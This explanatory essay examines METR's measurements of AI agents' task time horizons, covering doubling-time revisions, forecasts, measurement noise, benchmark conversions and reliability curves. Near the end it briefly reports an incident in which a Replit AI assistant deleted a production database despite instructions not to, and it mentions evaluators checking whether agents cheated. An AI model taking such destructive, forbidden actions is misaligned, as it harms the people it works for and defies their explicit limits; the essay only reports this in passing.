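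A one-time jump is another possibility. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the years before. It noted that the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out in April 2025, followed by growth close to the historical average. It expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. A trend line fitted across a one-time jump would project that gain forward as a permanently faster rate of growth.

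METR's January figures left a reasonable case for a bump. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon on the new suite doubled every 158 days, which is closer to Redwood's forecast than to 89 days. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide confidence interval. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 115 days, which made the case for a bump much weaker than it had been a few weeks earlier.

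One commentator, writing soon after the revision, argued that the change was real but temporary. The commentator estimated that horizons were now doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and expected this pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. The commentator attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. AI companies had been expanding it from a small base, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once it used a sizeable share of that power, its growth would have to slow, and the seven-month doubling time would return. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old one.

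The same commentator found some support for a real change outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is not expressed in human time. Progress on the ECI had also become roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The peculiarities of METR's suite can't explain that, although AI companies may have concentrated on the skills that benchmarks test.

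The slowdown did not seem to have come by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported that month that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Its main result, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, anyone who assumed in January that the doubling time would soon return to seven months would probably have underestimated growth in 2026.

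### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, two weeks before the revision. The longest 50% horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

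*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published on 5 March, explains how Cotra arrived at her forecast of 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few because the recent pace might be faster. Reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026 would require a doubling time of 174 days from Opus 4.5's release, and reaching 40 hours would require one of 132 days. The trend since 2024, a doubling every 109 days on the suite then in use, would have led to 62 hours. Her forecast therefore gave the trend since 2024 less than a one-in-five chance of continuing.

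By March Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its 12-hour time horizon was already half her median forecast for December. Even if growth had returned at once to a doubling every 196 days, 12 hours in February would have become about 38 by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and gave more weight to the software tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of these 19 tasks at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

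Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2024 on the new suite gives 124 hours for the same date. In under two months, she had moved her forecast from near the slowest of METR's three trends to near the fastest.

She also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning at that length. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project, unlike the job of fixing one bug. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might be able to plan a much larger project and hand out the parts to others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. To the extent it did, horizons would grow faster than any of the three trends implies.

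METR's suite could not show whether either of her forecasts was right. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and both 24 hours and 100 hours are well above that.

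## Measuring models that outgrow the test

By February 2026, METR's suite had too few hard tasks for the best models. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected "a regularization mistake", which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Regularization is a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted curve from taking extreme values when there is little data. Too strong a penalty makes the success curve too flat, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length and the horizon is overestimated. This affects models that fail few tasks the most, because their results do little to counteract the penalty.

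The 95% confidence interval that people usually quote for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, belongs to the corrected estimate. Cotra gave the two together on 5 March, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) did the same a month later in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of the interval is 5.5 times the corrected estimate, and the bottom is a little under half of it. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 16 months of progress at METR's rate for models since 2023, 131 days per doubling.

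### Why the upper bound is so high

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch near the maximum. Lee gives the example of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%.

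A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as a wider confidence interval. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Most of the evidence that Opus 4.6's horizon isn't far longer than 12 hours comes from its failures on 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. It never solved five of them, and some of its attempts at the other 14 failed. The suite has many tasks of one to five hours, so there is much more evidence that the horizon isn't far shorter than 12 hours.

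A single long task can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks, and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's passes exactly through the agent's success rate on them. If the agent solves five, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solves six, the horizon is 26 hours, with seven it is 45, and with eight it is 88. METR's real curve also has to fit the shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might still have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

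METR's method of resampling tasks to get the interval also pushes up the top of the interval. In each random sample, some task families appear more than once and others don't appear at all. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families in the suite. With that many, a sample leaves out any particular family 37% of the time and any particular three about 5% of the time. If an agent's clearest failures all came from three families, it would seem to succeed at almost everything in about one sample in twenty, and the curve fitted to that sample would not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. Only 2.5% of samples give a value above the top of a 95% interval, so these few samples would be enough to set it.

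Running the agent more often on the same tasks would provide little information compared with testing it on new ones, because repeated runs on a task tend to agree. METR makes six independent runs per task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the success curve fully explained the results, about 60% of these sets of six would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

New long tasks are expensive, however. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and in the original study about half of the attempts on longer tasks failed. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours; one is to fix a four-wheeled robot's control software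 so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

In January, METR's additional long tasks brought the top of Opus 4.5's interval down to 2.3 times the estimate. That improvement was lost with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months after Opus 4.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

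A measurement above the limit can still provide a useful lower bound. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is good evidence that its horizon was at least five hours, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether AI can already do half a day's programming. But someone who needs to be sure that a model *cannot* do a week's work has to rely on the top of the interval, for which the suite provides very little evidence.

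### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a harder suite, TH2, on 20 November. The full title of the post by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks estimated to be far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. It also includes judgement tasks, on which models did much worse.

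*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the figures to the technology publication The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models, but gives no success rate, confidence interval or starting year for the trend. The one-week figure most likely refers to 50% reliability, because METR's headline figures normally do, but readers couldn't know this from the article.

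Doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means growing tenfold in a year. That is almost the same as the 109 days that METR's first suite gave for models since 2024, and a little slower than the 89 days from the January suite. The doubling time has nearly halved since March 2025, but Faisal repeats Newsroom America's mistake about the original doubling time, which makes the pace look almost unchanged.

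The earlier measurements allow a rough check. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the January suite, and GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months later. Going from 214 minutes to 40 hours takes 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Opus 4.6 would not work as a starting point for this calculation, because its interval runs from well below 40 hours to well above it.

Models also reached week-long tasks sooner than the long-run trend implied. In April, Lee had extrapolated from a doubling time of six or seven months and expected models to reach week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

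The estimated task lengths are the weak point. Most of METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which for a task listed at 40 hours means 10 to 160 hours. A bias confined to the longest tasks would distort the trend because it would affect only the newest models. If the estimates for week-long tasks were all twice the true length, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours, and the doubling time since GPT-5 would be 5.2 months instead of 3.7. That is still shorter than the seven months METR first reported, so an error of this size could explain only part of the acceleration.

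### Estimating horizons from other benchmarks

METR can't measure every model. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the agent cheated. In August 2026, METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Some forecasters fill such gaps with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which covers many models that METR has not tested.

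The ECI comes from a formula much like METR's success curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic S-curve, which turns the difference between C and D into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of models and benchmark scores.

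To convert the index into hours, a forecaster takes the models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon, and uses that line to estimate the horizon of a model METR has not measured. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites one such estimate, which puts the 80% horizon of the best models as of 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam thinks such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

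Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives GPT-5 an ECI score of 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Epoch's comparison of leading models. If their horizons are 214 minutes and 40 hours, the 16-point difference corresponds to 3.5 doublings of the horizon, or about 4.6 points per doubling. Two models are too few for a proper conversion, but they are enough to show how large the errors might be.

The ECI covers much more than software, and a model's strengths can differ between fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. At 4.6 points per doubling, Astra's horizon would be 35% longer than Fable's based on the overall index, but Fable's would be 57% longer than Astra's based on the software index. Since METR's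 suite consists mainly of software tasks, the software index is probably the better guide, but forecasters need software scores for the older models too before they can convert it to a horizon.

A forum comment, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, provides an estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon that can be checked against METR's measurement. The commenter assumed that Anthropic's Opus models improve at the same rate as its Sonnet models and used the ECI to work out how far ahead of schedule Opus 4.5 was. This gave a horizon of about 200 minutes, while METR had measured 289, or 45% more. The commenter took METR's figure to be the outlier, which is possible because its confidence interval was very wide at the time.

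An error of 45% is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own measurement of Opus 4.6, so the ECI might do no worse than METR's old suite for a model above the 16-hour limit. But METR calls its measurements above that limit unreliable, so a forecaster who converts ECI scores into horizons that long has to extrapolate from shorter ones. The 26.7-hour figure suggests that this can go wrong. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 146 hours, more than three times the working week reported in November. The 26.7-hour and working-week figures could both be right only if the ratio has shrunk a great deal.

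Epoch has since changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates. These make it easier to state how certain a model's ECI score is, but converting the score into hours adds further error.

Inferred horizons also can't serve as independent evidence for METR's trend. The conversion treats each additional ECI point as the same percentage increase in hours, so a straight-line rise in the ECI always becomes exponential growth in the inferred horizon. A chart that mixes measured and inferred horizons can thus seem to confirm exponential growth over a long period, even though its last part is only the ECI converted to hours.

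### Ten times longer is not always equally hard

Longer tasks would give METR room to measure better models, but they would not settle what an increase in the horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian, in October 2026, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI and let the data determine the relation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log2(t))

In METR's version, f leaves its input unchanged, so difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian made f a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another. All 26 AI systems share the same f and b, and only a differs between them. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each system, but these splines predicted no better than the straight line. When the systems share one curve, results from all of them help locate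 its bends.

Nguyen and Fithian then added a second model, based on item response theory, in which each of the 228 tasks has its own difficulty. The time a task takes people predicts this difficulty only on average, so a 10-minute task can be harder for AI than a typical one-hour task. To test both models, they repeatedly fitted them on four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures.

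Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which the straight line cuts through the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time in general, but by only a fifth of a unit within that stretch. A model that improves by one unit every six months would need four months to get from 3 minutes to 30, and 20 months to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Its horizon would seem to rise quickly and then slow down, even though its ability grew steadily.

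METR's published chart doesn't show such a jump because METR fits a straight line to an agent's results on tasks of every length, and a local bend hardly affects that line. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability, the number a, after rescaling it to match METR's axis. The result was almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. GPT-4's four minutes is therefore better understood as an ability score expressed in minutes than as the length of task GPT-4 could do half the time. The published trend measures ability fairly well, but the minutes are less trustworthy in that range.

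For the strongest systems, all three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the corrections matter little for horizons of several hours. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond 30 hours, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that flattens after one day and later steepens again. If a week's work turned out to be barely harder for an AI than a day's, a modest improvement would raise the horizon from a day to a week. Forecasters would then see a burst of growth that might end where the curve steepened again. Cotra's idea that agents could split large projects into parts is one reason to expect something like this.

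Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, where task length had little to do with AI success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a 50% horizon in such cases, but it is little help in predicting which tasks an AI will manage.

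### What is left of "exponential progress"

Nguyen and Fithian replace METR's scale with a better one. Gregory Lewis, in a forum essay from August 2026, doubts that any scale for AI capability can do what people want from it. To say that progress is exponential, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each step is the same amount of capability. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C. Calling something "twice as hot" also requires a true zero, which Kelvin has and Celsius doesn't. Lewis argues that benchmarks usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who gets six questions out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

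Lewis applies this to METR's chart. On the January suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more in under three months than AI had gained in its whole previous history. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.2 doublings, equal to going from a two-second task to a 4.5-second one. Neither interpretation seems obviously right, and we can't determine from METR's data which axis to use.

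According to Lewis, METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on the suite, which fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the horizon tracks estimated ability. Lewis considers the steady climb on the ECI chart and the much steeper rise on the horizon chart to be essentially the same trend plotted on different axes. If so, the exponential probably has more to do with how human working time grows with difficulty than with AI.

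Lewis argues that the ECI doesn't solve this problem, because its equal steps depend on the choice of σ. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that this hardly changes the overall picture, and worries more that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If AI progress were stalling while each new benchmark distinguished ever finer differences, the scores might still show steady growth. Epoch's formula can detect this only by assuming that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

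Lewis thinks a shared flaw in measurement might explain the apparent acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. METR's measure is less vulnerable to this problem, because the time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on which models exist. But METR's selection of tasks does depend on them, and the January revision showed that a new selection can change the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Finding out how much of the acceleration, if any, the flaw explains would require benchmarks designed without current models in mind.

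METR's forecasts are still meaningful even if Lewis is right about all of this. Hours have a true zero, so a 12-hour task is twice as long as a 6-hour one. "The 50% horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every 3.6 months" is a claim about hours, and later measurements can prove it wrong. The projection formula uses only the starting horizon and the doubling time, so a forecaster can still estimate when the horizon will reach a month without deciding what capability is. Lewis does give good reasons to drop the separate claim that AI is becoming twice as capable every 3.6 months.

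The practical effects of a longer horizon don't follow either axis. Lewis suggests that an autopilot might be useless until it has eliminated all but a tiny fraction of a percent of its errors, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs on a small share of its attempts could already change the world. The same doubling of the horizon could therefore matter much more to a laboratory that can discard failed attempts than to an airline that can't.

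## From succeeding half the time to succeeding nearly always

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, but much useful work needs an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100. Estimating a 99% horizon from a 50% one requires an assumption about how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord proposed the simplest assumption in 2025.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, T50, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

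2^(−t/T50)

Ord thought that doubling the length of a task would square an agent's chance of success if long tasks consist of many steps, failing any one step ruins the result, and agents rarely recover from their mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon at any other reliability is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. For reliability q the fraction is ln(q)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32 for 80% and about 1/69 for 99%. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine would take another two years.

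The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, but the confidence interval in tdko's thread includes 44.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how machine parts wear out. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table compares Ord's formula with a logistic curve and a Weibull curve, both drawn through GPT-5's two published horizons. The Weibull curve passes through both horizons when k is 0.67.

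| Reliability | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 34 hours | 14 hours |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Ord's formula and the logistic curve give the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. When Hamilton fitted logistic and Weibull curves to all of METR's results instead of two points, the Weibull's 99% horizon was about 20 times shorter than the logistic's. METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, because the curves are nearly identical at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is.

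Hamilton found that the Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. This persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He now expects agents to do better than his formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He slightly prefers the Weibull model but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

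### What results at the end of a task can't show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard in the success curve doesn't imply that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be 71% on one-hour tasks, 55% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Despite the constant hazard, these rates are all within five percentage points of GPT-5's logistic curve. The average falls slowly because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

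Zhao proves more generally that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is consistent with all three.

Repeated runs on the same task help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as in a single run at a two-hour task of the same kind. If agents succeed in both one-hour runs more often than in the single two-hour run, the hazard rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's January suite and found a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord had concluded. But when Zhao used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the confidence intervals for all ten models also included a constant hazard.

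The test also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR records only whether an agent succeeded by the end, and it is usually impossible to tell from such data whether the assumption is false. Zhao therefore built an arithmetic task in which every step can be checked. The AI starts with a single digit and, at each step, multiplies by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the 24-step version.

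Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In three further experiments, success on the steps shared by both lengths was also lower in the longer task. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, the success rate on the first 48 fell by 32 percentage points. The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

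Small models doing arithmetic differ greatly from agents debugging software, and nobody has run the same comparison on METR's tasks. The experiments do show that a long task can be harder from its first step, perhaps because there is more to read, and not only because errors accumulate. Forecasters can't use an account of how agents fail to choose a column of the table until benchmark builders record whether agents are still on track at fixed checkpoints, as Zhao recommends.

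### Why there is no 99% horizon

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would avoid having to choose a curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Short tasks are harder to design and time, and a few broken ones could determine the result.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The whole January suite has 228. So many tasks are needed because an agent that really succeeds 99% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300, so even a perfect score would only just show that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow suite might leave out the kind of task the agent fails at in real use.

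To measure a 99% horizon, far fewer than 1% of the tasks must be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and the 99% horizon of every model would be zero. Telling the logistic and Weibull curves apart would take even more data. Hamilton estimates that this would require at least 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks if agents fail about one in 10,000.

Occasional failures on easy tasks already distort the published figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became much steeper. Because the curve depends so heavily on a few short tasks, it is a poor guide to the length of tasks a model can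 complete 99% of the time.

### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks fell between the two. It always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These fractions are based on few tasks, as *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite. But Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs across the whole January suite were all successes or all failures, which suggests a similar pattern.

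The difference matters a lot to anyone using an agent. The table compares an agent that has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task with one whose results split into thirds as GPT-5's do, assuming a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third.

| Outcome | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's thirds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 88% | 63% |
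| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 99.9% | 67% |
| A second attempt succeeds after a first success | 50% | 83% |
| A second attempt succeeds after a first failure | 50% | 17% |
| Ten attempts at the same task all succeed | 0.1% | 33% |
| Ten different tasks all succeed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Retrying helps much less than the 50% figure suggests. After one failure, the second agent's next attempt succeeds one time in six, and it never completes more than two thirds of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. Retrying also requires someone who can recognize a success. The agents may not be much help with this, because they have hardly improved at telling which tasks they will complete, according to a Princeton tracker of agent reliability.

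For recurring work, a few checked trials are very informative. If the second agent has succeeded at a task four times out of four, the probability that it will succeed a fifth time is 97%. Unlike someone with a one-off task, a company that needs the same report every week can find out whether the agent can produce it, provided that the reports are much the same from week to week.

Requiring agents to succeed on every one of several runs also gives a stricter horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At that ratio, GPT-5's 214-minute horizon on the January suite would become about an hour and a half.

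Chaining different tasks is much harder. Both agents in the table have a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing ten in a row, and an agent would need 93% reliability on each task to have an even chance. Checking each task and retrying failures can get an agent through the chain only if there is no task it always fails. GPT-5 always fails about a third of the tasks, so fewer than 2% of ten-task chains would meet that condition, and in the rest a person would have to take over some of the work. Checks between stages can still help with tasks the agent is able to do. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

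The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the horizon for a task picked at random. At 50% the two are the same. At 80% the horizon for a random task is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

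For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR published a figure of 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty, which is plausible because those estimates are rough. Someone deciding whether to delegate an unfamiliar task needs the random-task figure, but Moss's and the statistician's estimates of it for Opus 4.5 differ more than tenfold.

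### Which reliability suits which decision

The reliability a user needs depends on what a failure costs and how easily someone can spot it. Suppose a task takes a person L hours, checking the agent's result takes c hours, and a failure does damage worth F hours of work, after which the person does the task anyway. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, delegating saves time if the agent's chance of success is above

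(c + F)/(L + F)

For a two-hour task with a 20-minute check that catches every failure before it does harm, the threshold is 17%. GPT-5's 50% is well above that, and even its predicted 26% on eight-hour tasks might be good enough. If nobody checks the result and a failure sets people back 100 hours, the threshold rises to 98%, which METR gives as the minimum for automating some work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) mentions a failure that may have set people back even more, in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

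At 98% reliability, the three curves give GPT-5 a horizon of 40 seconds to four minutes. A two-hour 50% horizon is therefore no evidence that an agent can do a two-hour task unattended, unless trials have shown that it always completes that task.

Low reliability can be enough to cause harm. If an attacker needs only one success and each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. The 10% horizon is then more relevant than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it is 7.6 hours if the hazard is constant and 34 hours on the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters even more for longer tasks. On a task of one working week, GPT-5's chance per attempt is about 1 in 190,000 with a constant hazard and 1 in 11 on the logistic curve.

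However, attempts on the same target may not be independent. If the agent always fails against one company's defences, the attacker gains nothing by trying again and has to find another company. An attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm needs high reliability, like a business with no one to check the agent's work. Risk assessors therefore have to consider both how long the horizon is and how many attempts someone could make before anyone noticed.

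A 50% success rate remains the sensible choice for tracking progress because it is the easiest level to estimate. But it can be used to forecast more reliable AI only if time horizons at higher success rates grow at the same pace.

### Whether the 50% and 80% trends run parallel

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the trends at 50% and 80% are "very similar". In the original study, the doubling times were 212 and 213 days. On a logistic curve, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the steepness, so the trends are parallel only if newer models' curves are as steep as those of older ones. The steepness values that Zhao fitted on the January suite imply these ratios:

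| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 241 minutes | 42 minutes | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 minutes | 52 minutes | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 minutes | 63 minutes | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 minutes | 68 minutes | 9.8 |

Zhao's horizons differ somewhat from METR's because the fitting methods differ slightly. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled 2.7 times and the 80% horizon only 1.7 times. At face value, the trends are no longer parallel, and the doubling time at 80% is about 1.6 times as long as at 50%.

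Much of this gap probably comes from errors in the test's estimated task lengths, which inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons and lower all models' 80% horizons. When METR tried to correct for these errors, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. METR's rough guess is that 80% horizons should be about 20% higher in general, which would lower Claude Opus 4's ratio to about 4. A rise from 4 to 6 is only about half a doubling, and METR considers the corrections very uncertain.

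Some evidence also suggests that the steepness hasn't changed. METR predicted results on held-out tasks best when it gave all models the same steepness, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this generally worked better than fitting each model separately. Hamilton likewise found no link between k and a model's size. But these fits depend mostly on success rates in the middle of the curve, so they provide little evidence about 99% success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives a reason for doubt, reporting that accuracy improved over 24 months of new models but overall reliability barely did.

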